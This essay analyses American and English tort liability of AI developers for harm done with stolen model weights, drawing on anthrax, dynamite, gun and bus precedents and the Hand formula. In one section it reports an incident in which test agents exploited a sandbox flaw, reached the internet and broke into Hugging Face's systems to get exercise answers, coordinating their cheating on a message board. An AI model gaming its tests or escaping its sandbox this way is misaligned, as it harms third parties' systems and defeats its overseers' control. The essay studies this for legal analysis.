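# Liability for Harm Done with Stolen Frontier AI Model Weights

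## What a stolen model lets a thief do, and what a claim for damages must prove

Liability for stolen model weights concerns whether a company that trained a powerful AI model must compensate people whom a thief injures with a copy of it. The thief may be unknown, abroad or penniless, and the company is usually none of these, so injured people have an obvious reason to seek money from the company. Their claim would fall under tort law, the private law that decides when one party must pay for harm to another. American courts have long experience with stolen cars, guns and explosives, but a stolen AI model would be new to them and differs from a stolen gun in ways that matter to a claim.

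A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. Training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers inside the function, called the model weights, until the outputs are good. RAND, an American research organisation, described the weights in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are very expensive to produce. The handful of companies at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them) and their cloud-computing partners are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems, according to Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. The developer (the company that trained the model and held the weights)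 may not notice the theft for some time, because the original stays where it was.

Most people use a frontier model by sending requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls. Criminals can misuse a model this way, but the developer can screen and record requests, close accounts, or withdraw the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer can do none of these things.

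Much of what makes a commercial model safe also sits outside the weights. The service OpenAI sells to customers includes classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests), standing instructions to the model, and a second model that can review risky actions before they happen. In an August 2026 technical report on an incident described below, OpenAI tested how readily its models would break into computer systems that were off limits. It found that the customer version's software and standing instructions could cut that tendency by more than a factor of 100. This is the company's own finding, and it concerns models that strayed without any instruction to attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the same safeguards would stop a criminal who wants an attack. It does show that the protection comes from parts of the service that a thief who copies only the weights would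 not have.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. After that, there is no log for the police or a claimant's lawyer to obtain. The holder can pass on more copies, and the developer cannot recall any of them, so one lapse in security exposes the public for as long as the model is useful to criminals. That period is limited because running a large model takes costly computers and the copy becomes dated as newer models appear, some of them free to download.

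### Theft, release, distillation and escape

Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it in private, so the developer loses control of it just as it would after a theft. The title of an October 2026 CBS News piece names two resulting concerns: *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If a published model caused harm, the dispute would be about whether the developer tested it enough or should have published it at all, whereas after a theft it would be about how the developer stored weights it meant to keep private.

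Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights. The distiller sends the model a very large number of questions through its ordinary service and trains another model on the answers. The new model has its own weights and imitates the first, usually imperfectly. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, warned that six China-based companies had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. American officials tend to call it theft. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", in a post that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quoted in July. But a distiller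 has to go through the developer's own service, where the developer can count the requests and close the accounts. Any later injury comes from a model that the distiller trained, so a victim would have to argue that the developer should have policed its customers better, not that it left the weights exposed.

A model can also do harm without being stolen, by breaking out of its developer's control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own, inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct access to the internet. It left the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on those looked for another way to score. From July 8 some of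 them exploited a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and data sets, might hold the answers. According to OpenAI, between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of the workers that process data sets on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had been using an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. It did not cover the extent of the break-in, so the damage figures rely on the companies' own accounts. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's,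 had escaped internal testing.

For several days neither company knew that the intruder was OpenAI's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about whether its own data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21, and by July 23 it had shut down the internal research models mainly responsible and locked down their weights.

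OpenAI could match the records and stop the models because they were running on its own systems. If a thief had been running a stolen copy elsewhere, Hugging Face would have had no developer's records to compare with its own, and OpenAI could not have shut the copy down. An escape is still easier for a claimant in one respect, because no criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the damage.

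### What a claimant has to prove

A tort claim is a civil suit in which an injured person, called the claimant or plaintiff, sues a defendant for money. A defendant who loses does not go to prison, and the claimant need only show that each part of the case is more likely true than not. In the United States and England, judges have made most of this law case by case, and legislatures can change it. Each American state has its own version, so courts in two states could reach different results on the same theft.

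In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that American law already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. A company owes this duty to everybody whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not come from a contract, so a patient who has never heard of the developer may be able to rely on it. They write that a developer may have to pay if it was negligent in "developing, storing, or releasing" a system that does physical harm. Their three examples are a computer worm that escapes from a test, a released model that misbehaves, and a released model that a criminal misuses. None involves stolen weights, so the paper's application to theft rests largely on the word "storing".

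The ordinary claim is in negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. The claimant has to establish five elements:

- Duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to expose people like the claimant to this sort of harm.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than the duty required, a matter on which RAND's five security levels for model weights offer one possible yardstick.
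- But-for cause: without the breach, the harm would not have happened.
- Proximate cause: the harm was closely enough related to the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless in the first place.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates, such as bodily injury or broken property.

To win damages, a victim must prove every element of the claim. For example, a developer with very poor security is not liable to the victims in negligence if the attackers would have done the same damage without the stolen model.

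Strict liability removes the second element, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. The law reserves it for a few categories, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. It could decide a case over stolen weights if the developer took every reasonable precaution and a very capable attacker still got in. The developer would owe nothing in negligence, but it may owe full damages under strict liability if the claimant can still prove cause and damage.

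Courts would probably start from negligence. In the August 2026 Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan argues, with some qualifications, that negligence is also the better main rule for this technology. If courts do apply negligence, much of a lawsuit would be about how good the developer's security was and how good it should have been.

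### Thefts and lawsuits so far

As of December 5, 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights that a frontier developer was keeping secret. Accusations that foreign companies steal American AI are common, but the best documented concern distillation. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one has reasons to keep quiet.

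The closest decided case is criminal. The Justice Department prosecuted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for taking the company's confidential AI technology, and a jury found him guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The February 2025 indictment contained fourteen counts and described seven categories of secrets. Google was the victim, so the trial did not address what Google might owe an outsider injured by someone using the stolen material.

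No injured person appears to have sued a developer over a stolen model. None of the suits that Axios described in August concerns stolen weights. They include a dozen against OpenAI, which allege among other things that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful deaths and mental distress, and others by patients who say that health insurers' AI systems improperly denied them care. A news article may not cover every suit, and a dispute could have settled before anyone filed it, but a suit of this kind would be hard to miss. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. Axios takes this as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws, which would be different from a victim's claim for damages.

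### A bribed insider and a hospital network

There is no real case to follow, so this section uses an invented one. A developer holds the unpublished weights of a frontier model. An employee takes a bribe and copies them. Someone alters the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and months after the theft a criminal group uses it to attack a hospital's computer network. Patients die because their treatment fails or comes too late. The attack also destroys equipment, and several of the hospital's suppliers lose income while the hospital is out of action. The police never catch the group.

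Most of this is plausible. Ding's conviction shows that insiders steal secrets. As for the attack, the agents in the July incident went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's report advises organisations in every industry to treat deliberate attacks of this type as a credible near-term threat.

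The victims in the example suffered different kinds of loss, which the law treats differently. The families of the dead patients claim for bodily injury, the harm that tort law protects against most readily. The hospital has lost property. The suppliers have lost only money, and the attack damaged nothing they owned. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts are much less willing to make a careless defendant pay for it.

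This section leaves open for now how good the developer's security was, because so much of the law depends on it. Even without that fact, the claimants will find it harder to prove that this model did the damage, because months passed between the theft and the attack and the model was changed. The developer is also the only defendant worth suing, since the group has vanished and a bribed employee is unlikely to have the money to compensate a hospital. The developer will argue that other people committed these crimes and that it was itself a victim of the theft.

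## Whether a developer must answer for a thief's crimes

The developer can put that argument to a court in two ways. It can say that it never owed the patients a duty of care, because people do not normally have to protect strangers from criminals. Or it can accept the duty and say that the attack was a superseding cause, a later event that a court treats as ending the first wrongdoer's responsibility. Both arguments depend largely on how foreseeable the crime was, and often on the same facts. They differ mainly in who decides them. The judge decides whether there was a duty, and can dismiss a claim before either side has gathered evidence. Superseding cause is a question of proximate cause, which normally goes to a jury unless reasonable jurors could not disagree.

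### The general duty and its exceptions

American judges often take guidance from the Restatements of Torts, which summarize the case law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes the Restatements, and they bind only courts that have adopted them. The general rule, in Section 7 of the Third Restatement, is that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care.

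Courts make exceptions, several of which concern crime. A shop that sells cars or guns can foresee that a few customers will drive recklessly or shoot someone, but the trade is lawful and ordinary. Under a comment to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, judges should consider the public-policy effects of claims against such shops before letting a jury decide whether the shop should have screened its customers. On this basis, courts have ruled that a car dealer has no duty to check whether a buyer has a valid licence.

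Section 315 of the Second Restatement contains an older exception, under which nobody has a duty to control another person's behaviour to protect a third person without a special relationship to one of the two, such as an innkeeper has with guests. A developer has no such relationship with patients it has never dealt with. The patients' lawyers would answer with section 302B, under which conduct can be negligent because it exposes people to an unreasonable risk of someone else's crime. A comment limits this to defendants who have a special responsibility to the victim, or whose own "affirmative act" created a high risk of such a crime. Much of the argument about duty is therefore over whether weak security is an act or only a failure to act.

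Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, which concerns causation, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent. A locksmith who leaves a customer's door open is careless only because a burglar might walk in, so it would be odd if the burglary ended the locksmith's responsibility. Model weights are a harder case because there are two crimes, a theft and a later attack. The security is plainly meant to prevent theft, but the theft by itself injures only the developer. Victims of the attack can rely on section 449 only if the attack was also among the hazards that made the security careless.

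### The anthrax letters

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over the anthrax letters posted to addresses in Florida, New York and Washington in the autumn of 2001. Robert Stevens, a photo editor at the tabloid publisher American Media in Boca Raton, was the first of five people to die. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the federal government and Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation. She alleged that the anthrax came from the army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, or from another facility that had received it from there. According to her complaint, samples had gone missing from the army laboratory as early as 1992, and the government still had not secured the laboratory's samples properly. She also alleged that Battelle had hired people to work with anthrax without checking their backgrounds.

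The government replied that it owed no protection to a stranger and could not control an unidentified criminal. The trial judge, Daniel Hurley, let the case continue, though he acknowledged that no American court had applied section 302B to bioterrorism. In *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute* (2007), three federal appeal judges on the Eleventh Circuit could find no Florida decision that settled the matter. They wondered whether a gun-shop owner who regularly left the door unlocked, despite past thefts, would escape liability if a criminal killed someone with a gun stolen from the shop.

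Federal courts apply state law to claims like this one, and they can ask the state's highest court to resolve an unsettled point, which is called certifying a question. The judges asked whether a laboratory that handles "ultra-hazardous materials" owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent someone from intercepting and spreading them. They also asked whether, if it does not, a duty arises when a laboratory fails to respond reasonably to a history of losses or thefts.

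The Supreme Court of Florida held by four votes to one, in *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), that laboratories do owe the public this care, so it did not need to consider the history of thefts separately. Under Florida law, someone who creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must normally act carefully toward the people it threatens, and greater risks require greater care. The government argued that it had at most failed to act. The court disagreed because the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax, and poor security made that work more dangerous to people like Stevens. It cited a leading textbook's comparison to a train driver who fails to blow the whistle, which counts as operating the train carelessly even though it is a kind of inaction.

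The majority also stressed that potential victims can do little to protect themselves once anthrax is loose. Nobody could measure the full extent of the risk, which the majority counted as a reason to let the case go ahead. Justice Wells dissented. He thought strict liability rules governed ultrahazardous materials and protected only people whom a laboratory should recognise as likely victims, not the public at large.

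The ruling came early in the case, so the court assumed that the allegations were true. It also pointed out that a claimant who establishes a duty can still lose on proximate cause. The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to Hurley in a second *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute* (2009). In 2011, shortly before Hurley was due to decide whether the case should go to trial, the government agreed to pay the family $2.5 million, the news organisation ProPublica reported. The government admitted no fault, and no court decided whether the mailer's crime was a superseding cause.

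By then the FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army laboratory who had killed himself in 2008, though it never found hard proof. The family's lawyers eventually argued that the laboratory should have stopped him from handling anthrax after learning of his treatment for mental health problems. The government answered that taxpayers are not liable for an employee's unpredictable violence. A case about a bribed AI employee would involve much the same dispute. According to ProPublica, the settlement also kept many documents about the government's biological weapons programme out of public view. A developer might likewise pay to settle a case so that its security records stay private.

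### Stolen explosives

Courts have more experience with explosives, which ordinary businesses use and criminals also want. Early on December 7, 1973, four young men broke into a magazine, a building for storing explosives, outside Anchorage, Alaska. They had apparently stolen explosives from the site a day or two before and set a charge to hide the evidence. About 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up, damaging buildings within two miles and some beyond. An earthquake station about 30 miles away recorded the blast. An insurance company and others sued Yukon Equipment, which ran the magazine, and the chemical company du Pont, which leased it.

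In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held both companies liable without asking whether they had been careless. The court considered it settled by more than a century of decisions that anyone who stores or uses explosives must pay for the damage when they go off. Other courts weigh several factors before they call an activity abnormally dangerous, but the Alaska court saw no need to. It held the companies liable even though the federal government had set the land aside for storing explosives.

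The companies also argued that the thieves' decision to set off the charge was a superseding cause. The court accepted that this defence can apply even under strict liability, but rejected it on the facts. It asked whether, looking back, it seemed "highly extraordinary" that the defendant's conduct had led to the harm. The companies knew that burglars had broken into their magazines at least six times before, mostly to steal explosives, and the court thought it not so uncommon for thieves to destroy premises to cover up a theft. An explosion at the site was also the kind of harm that storing explosives there threatened, so the victims did not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the details.

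An Indiana family lost a similar claim three years later. On February 10, 1975, dynamite exploded at the home of Charles Bridges, killing his 12-year-old son and injuring Bridges and another son. A federal chemist found that the residue resembled explosives stored at a Kentucky Stone plant about a hundred miles away. About forty sticks had disappeared from the plant roughly three weeks earlier. Bridges sued the company and a man named William Webb, whom he accused of setting off the dynamite.

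In *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc*, the trial judge assumed that the company had stored the dynamite negligently but still ruled for the company on proximate cause. The Court of Appeals of Indiana reversed in 1980. Federal rules required steel doors, protected padlocks, daily stock records, inspections at least every three days, and a report of any theft within 24 hours of its discovery. Congress had passed the underlying statute after hearing that police had counted 4,330 bombings in under 16 months. The judges thought that because the rules were so plainly about theft and misuse, a jury could find that the company should have foreseen both.

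The Supreme Court of Indiana, in *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc.* (1981), threw out that decision and restored the judgment for the company. It held that the theft, the journey to Indiana, the preparation of the explosive, the trespass and the detonation were together a superseding cause. It rejected Alaska's rule that storing explosives always brings liability without fault, and preferred to decide each case on its circumstances. It also distinguished *Yukon* on its facts. The Anchorage explosion had immediately damaged the area around the magazine, while this one came nearly three weeks after the theft and over a hundred miles away. The company had also promptly reported the missing dynamite to federal authorities.

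The Indiana court also rejected a rule excusing owners whenever a thief was involved, however negligent the owners had been. It had ruled in 1916 for a company whose dynamite a 14-year-old took from a dilapidated shed, but it now said that such a blanket rule would defy the state's explosives laws. It expressly limited its decision to the facts of the case, without explaining which of them mattered most. Justice DeBruler, dissenting, would have let a jury decide. Indiana juries could already decide whether illegally supplying someone with alcohol was a proximate cause of that person's drunk driving, and he thought stolen dynamite was even more likely to endanger others.

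### Stolen guns and vehicles

On June 27, 2015, a federal ranger on a family trip parked on the San Francisco waterfront and left a loaded pistol in a backpack in the car. A thief smashed the windows and took the backpack, and the ranger reported it at once. Four days later, Juan Francisco Lopez-Sanchez found the pistol, wrapped in cloth, beside a bench about half a mile away. He fired it, apparently at nothing. The bullet bounced off the ground and killed Kathryn Steinle, who was walking with her father. Nobody knows who stole the pistol or how it got to the bench.

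The trial judge ruled that the ranger owed Steinle no duty. He added that the "separation in time, space, actors, and conduct" would break the chain of causation in any case, as Courthouse News reported. The Ninth Circuit, in *James Steinle v. United States* (2021), relied on causation alone. Applying California law, it listed six events between the parked car and the death and called the connection too remote for any jury to consider. It accepted that a crime does not automatically excuse a careless defendant. But under a comment to section 34 of the Third Restatement, a later act that is unforeseeable, unusual or highly culpable may put the harm outside the risk for which the defendant is liable. The court also cited decisions from Missouri and Montana in favor of gun owners. In those cases, boys had taken guns from a night stand and an unlocked truck and killed someone through recklessness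 or by accident.

English law is no more favorable to victims. In April 1988 a driver for London Country Bus left a minibus at a stop outside a pub in Epsom, unlocked and with the key in the ignition. The driver due to take over felt unwell and never came. The company knew the bus was there. Late at night someone drove it away and, a short distance from the stop, hit and killed Jacqueline Topp, who was cycling.

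In *Topp v London Country Bus (South West) Ltd* (1993), the England and Wales Court of Appeal held that a bus company owed no duty of care to a woman killed by a thief driving its bus. The court saw no real difference from an earlier case in which someone had taken a bus from an open station where about 35 stood ready to drive away. The lawyer for the woman's husband had to accept Lord Goff's general proposition from 1987 that even a defendant who is at fault is not responsible for an injury that a stranger "deliberately chooses to do". He argued that an unlocked bus near a pub was in a special category of danger, but the judges disagreed and thought leaving it there was very different from handing a car to a driver who is plainly drunk.

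A Florida appeals court was more sympathetic in 2005. Employees of the car-rental company Avis had been taking cars from its lot and renting them out in "side deals". Avis knew but put no security procedures in place, and one of the cars later collided with a woman named Hewitt. As the Eleventh Circuit recounted, the appeals court held that Avis might have owed her a duty to secure its cars, and left for trial whether the company had created a foreseeable risk. So the owner of even a useful, commonplace object like a car can have a duty to secure it after ignoring a series of thefts.

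### Careless storage of model weights

Ramakrishnan applies the general rules to a developer that guards its weights poorly against insiders. In his example, an insider steals the model and uses a dangerous capability to kill many people. He argues that the general duty in section 7 covers the developer. Courts sometimes make an exception for criminal misuse, but by his account they often do not make one when the criminal stole a dangerous thing from the defendant, at least if the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe. He takes the same view of weights that a foreign adversary intercepts on their way to a government agency for testing. He would also apply negligence law if the developer gave a copy to an outside tester without properly vetting the tester, and a criminal who worked there stole and misused the model.

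The word "often" has little support. His footnote cites only one decision, *Stevens*, which comes from one state and rests on unproven facts. *Bridges* and *Steinle* do not contradict him, because both appeals were decided on proximate cause, but the victims' families still received no compensation.

A developer would object that it created no risk because it made useful software that criminals turned into a weapon. The answer that Florida gave the government works at least as well here. A developer does much more than stand by while a criminal hurts someone, since it builds the model, gives it its abilities, and decides where to keep copies and which employees can access them.

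The policy exceptions are a more serious obstacle. Ramakrishnan himself thinks judges may need to screen many claims about misuse closely and dismiss some early. General-purpose models bring large benefits to people who do not pay for them, and the possible misuses are so varied that insurance is hard to arrange. He leaves open how far liability for misuse should extend. But the benefits he wants to protect come mostly from releasing models and giving them useful abilities, and the public gains little from careless storage. Tight security does hinder some research, since researchers who study a model's inner workings generally need the weights themselves. A court can allow for that when it decides which precautions were reasonable, without holding that the developer owed no care.

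Judges may worry more about the number of possible claimants, because a stolen model could injure people almost anywhere. The Florida majority thought a risk too large to measure was a reason to hear the case, but Justice Wells would not extend a duty to the general public. Another state's court could easily agree with him.

### Whether weights are more like anthrax or a car

Florida's ruling covers "ultrahazardous" materials and the English ruling covers a minibus, so a developer's liability may depend largely on which of them a judge thinks a model resembles. Most people who use frontier models use them for ordinary work, much as they use cars. A thief may want the weights to run a cheap chatbot or to help a rival company catch up, whereas there are few comparable reasons to steal anthrax.

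In other respects a stolen model is more like anthrax than a car. Someone with a copied model can attack many targets at once and nobody can recall the copies, whereas a joyrider endangers the people on a few streets and the police can take the car back. Patients can do nothing to protect themselves from such an attack, and victims' inability to protect themselves was one of the Florida majority's reasons for recognising a duty. The hospital can protect itself somewhat by installing security updates and keeping backups.

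The best approach is probably to look at what the particular model can do. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's claim in April 2026 that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He also notes that the company gave a powerful recent model to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. A developer that holds back a model because criminals could misuse it will struggle to persuade a jury that it could not foresee criminal misuse. If the stolen model could do little more than draft emails, the comparison with a minibus would be much fairer.

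A developer's liability can also change with time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese models with the same hacking abilities would be free to download within a year and a half. Few judges would compare a stolen model to anthrax once anyone could legally get an equivalent, because the stolen copy would then add little danger.

Dynamite is perhaps the closest match. Many businesses use it lawfully, it is very dangerous in the wrong hands, and some thieves want it for that reason. One difference is that detailed federal rules on doors and padlocks showed that Congress had expected dynamite thefts. For AI, Ramakrishnan points to California and New York statutes that require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against the misuse of dangerous capabilities. A claimant could cite these as evidence that legislators foresaw the misuse, though a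 duty to disclose is weaker support than a rule about locks. In *Bridges*, the dynamite case most like the hospital attack, the family lost.

### Delay, distance and alteration

If a court accepts that the developer had a duty, the developer will point to everything that happened between the theft and the attack. Distance should count for little, because anyone with a copy of the weights can attack a hospital on another continent as easily as one across the street. The distance of a hundred miles counted against the Bridges family. That makes some sense for explosives, which mainly threaten people who live nearby when they are badly stored.

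The months of delay are harder to dismiss. The gap between theft and harm was four days in *Steinle* and about three weeks in *Bridges*. With a gun or dynamite, every extra week gives the police more time to find it and other people more time to interfere. That matters less for copies that nobody can recall, and a delay of several months would be expected after such a theft. A judge who follows Indiana might still think several months too long. Maureen Stevens alleged that some samples had gone missing nine years before the letters, but her case settled before any court decided whether such a gap mattered.

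The Supreme Court of Indiana relied partly on prompt reporting, and a developer that told the authorities as soon as it discovered the theft could make the same argument. An early warning gives hospitals some chance to prepare, though it does not recover the weights. A developer that noticed the theft only after the attack could not use this argument.

The developer will also say that the model used against the hospital was no longer the one it had made, because someone had trained away the refusals. The Indiana court did include the preparation of the explosive among the superseding events it listed. But removing refusals is such an obvious step for a thief that a reasonable developer would plan its security expecting it. The Stevens family also had to explain a change, and their lawyers argued that a tiny amount of anthrax could have left the laboratory in any number of ways and that the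 culprit could have grown trillions of spores from it. The developer's argument would be stronger if the thieves had spent a year teaching the model to do something it could not do before.

The number of people involved is probably the families' biggest problem. In Ramakrishnan's example, the insider who steals the model also uses it. In the hospital case, an employee took the bribe, someone altered the model, and a criminal group carried out the attack. The Ninth Circuit emphasized that at least two other people had acted criminally or negligently before Steinle died. In the Montana case it cited, two crimes and one grossly negligent act were enough to end the gun owner's liability.

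But chance played a large part in the gun cases. The shooters fired recklessly or by accident, and nobody knows why the pistol was lying near a bench in San Francisco. Chance plays a much smaller part when criminals obtain a model that is good at hacking and use it to hack. Under the Supreme Court of Alaska's reasoning, the exact sequence of events need not be foreseeable if the kind of harm was. That would cover the hospital attack but not an injury to a cyclist whom the bribed employee hit while driving away with the copy, because preventing road accidents is not why weights need protection.

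A judge who wants to excuse the developer can still find authority for it. The comment to section 34 allows a court to consider how culpable the thief's crime was, and an attack that kills hospital patients is about as culpable as a crime can be. Under section 449, the same attack does not excuse the developer if the danger of such an attack was part of what made the security careless. The two are not strictly inconsistent, but the comment favors excusing the developer and section 449 favors holding it liable. An American judge could reasonably give more weight to either.

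### The families' claim

In Florida, the families of the dead patients would have a good chance of defeating a motion to dismiss. If the judge regarded the weights as ultrahazardous, the families would not need to show earlier thefts, because the duty that the Supreme Court of Florida recognised does not depend on them. If the judge thought the weights were more like rental cars, past incidents would matter. Yukon Equipment knew of six break-ins and Avis knew about the side deals, but a developer that had never lost any weights would say it had no such warning. The families would reply that the whole industry had been on notice, citing RAND's report and Linwei Ding's conviction.

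Because an employee took a bribe, the families could also allege careless hiring and supervision, as Maureen Stevens did against Battelle. The developer chose this employee, decided what the employee could access and was able to monitor the employee, so it cannot call the thief a stranger. The claim would be strong if managers had ignored warning signs and weak if there were none.

The injured plaintiffs are most likely to lose on proximate cause. No court in the decisions described here upheld damages for someone injured by a stolen object away from the scene of the theft. The plaintiffs could realistically aim to convince the judge that reasonable jurors could disagree, and then settle. The hospital could make the same arguments about its ruined equipment, since damage to property counts as physical harm. Its suppliers lost only income, so the general duty in section 7 does not help them.

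The result may also depend on where the hospital is. The anthrax in the Stevens case allegedly came from Maryland, but the courts applied Florida law because Maryland's own rule was to use the law of the place of injury. Under that rule, a California developer would face the law of the state where the patients died. The developer would rely on *Bridges* under Indiana law and on *Steinle* under California law, although *Steinle* is a federal court's reading of California law and does not bind the state's own judges.

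Families suing in England would have a weaker case, because Lord Goff's proposition and a Court of Appeal decision are against them on whether the developer owed a duty at all. They could argue that weights belong in the special category of danger that the judges declined to extend to a minibus, or that a bribed employee is not a stranger to the developer. But the criminals who deliberately attacked the hospital were strangers to the developer.

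## How much security counts as reasonable care

If a court accepts that the developer owed the patients a duty of care, their families must then prove breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its position. A jury normally decides this with very little guidance. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, defines negligence as "the failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm to oneself or to others" and leaves the jurors to decide how a careful person would have acted. The theft alone does not prove breach, since thieves sometimes rob careful companies too. So the lawyers will argue about what better security would have cost and how much it would have helped, citing other developers' practice and any relevant legislation.

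### Weighing cost against expected harm

The best-known test of breach, the Hand formula, comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L.

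P multiplied by L is the expected harm. For example, a 1% chance of losing $100 million is an expected harm of $1 million. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with the expected harm it removes. Precautions should also be assessed one step at a time, because a package can save more than it costs overall even though its last part costs more than it saves.

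In an example from a footnote in Ramakrishnan's article, a developer faces a 2% risk of a catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in damage, and it can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime.

| Regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Remaining expected harm | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm this step removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | – | – |
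| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step passes easily. Even the last one removes more than five dollars of expected harm for each dollar spent. A developer that stopped at the advanced regime would therefore be careless under the formula, although it had already cut the risk by three-quarters. A developer with the comprehensive regime would still leave $200 million of expected harm. If the catastrophe happened anyway, the victims would lose in negligence unless they could identify a further precaution worth its cost. (Ramakrishnan gives his developer only $5 billion in assets, which affects its incentives but not the care that the formula requires.)

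The figures are invented. A real jury would have to rely on rough estimates from experts, and the direction of any error would matter. If all the probabilities were a tenth as high, the basic regime would still save $200 million for $10 million, and the advanced step would save $100 million for $40 million. The comprehensive step would cost more than it saved, at $150 million for $80 million. Uncertainty about the probabilities is therefore a better excuse for skipping an expensive measure than for skipping a cheap one.

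The size of the possible loss matters just as much. With the original probabilities, the basic regime is worth buying only if that loss exceeds $1 billion, and the comprehensive step only if it exceeds $37.5 billion. An attack on one hospital would probably cause a smaller loss than either amount. The families should therefore ask the jury to count all the harm a thief could foreseeably do with the weights, not only the harm to their relatives. This is also fairer, because the developer had to choose its security before anyone knew who the victims would be.

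The burden of security includes more than the price of equipment and guards. Tight restrictions also slow research, and a developer in a close race with competitors may mind the delay more than the expense. But good security also protects the developer's own enormous investment from rivals, so some of the spending pays for itself.

Claimants usually point to a specific precaution the company left out, which is more effective than attacking its security as a whole. In the hospital case, the families could argue that the developer should have required a second employee to approve any access to the weights. They could also argue that it should have limited how much data could leave the computers that held them. The weights of a frontier model are a very large file, so a low limit makes copying slow and easy to notice. Both measures cost little compared with training the model, and both are aimed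 at the kind of employee who took the bribe.

### What other developers do

Judge Hand decided another towing case fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928, two tugs pulling coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the storm forecast. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says the tug owner lost despite following common practice, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo.

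In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand thought there was no settled custom on radio receivers, because some tugs carried them and others did not. But he added that a custom of going without them would not have excused the owner, since a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, and courts ultimately decide what care is required.

Custom therefore helps claimants more than defendants. If most frontier developers require two people to approve access to weights and one does not, that developer would need a good explanation. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. But a developer that does what everyone else does can still be found negligent. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, makes the same point about AI engineers, but adds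 that nobody expects a reasonable engineer to adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice. So a developer would not be careless merely for failing to install an experimental chip that keeps weights encrypted while the model runs.

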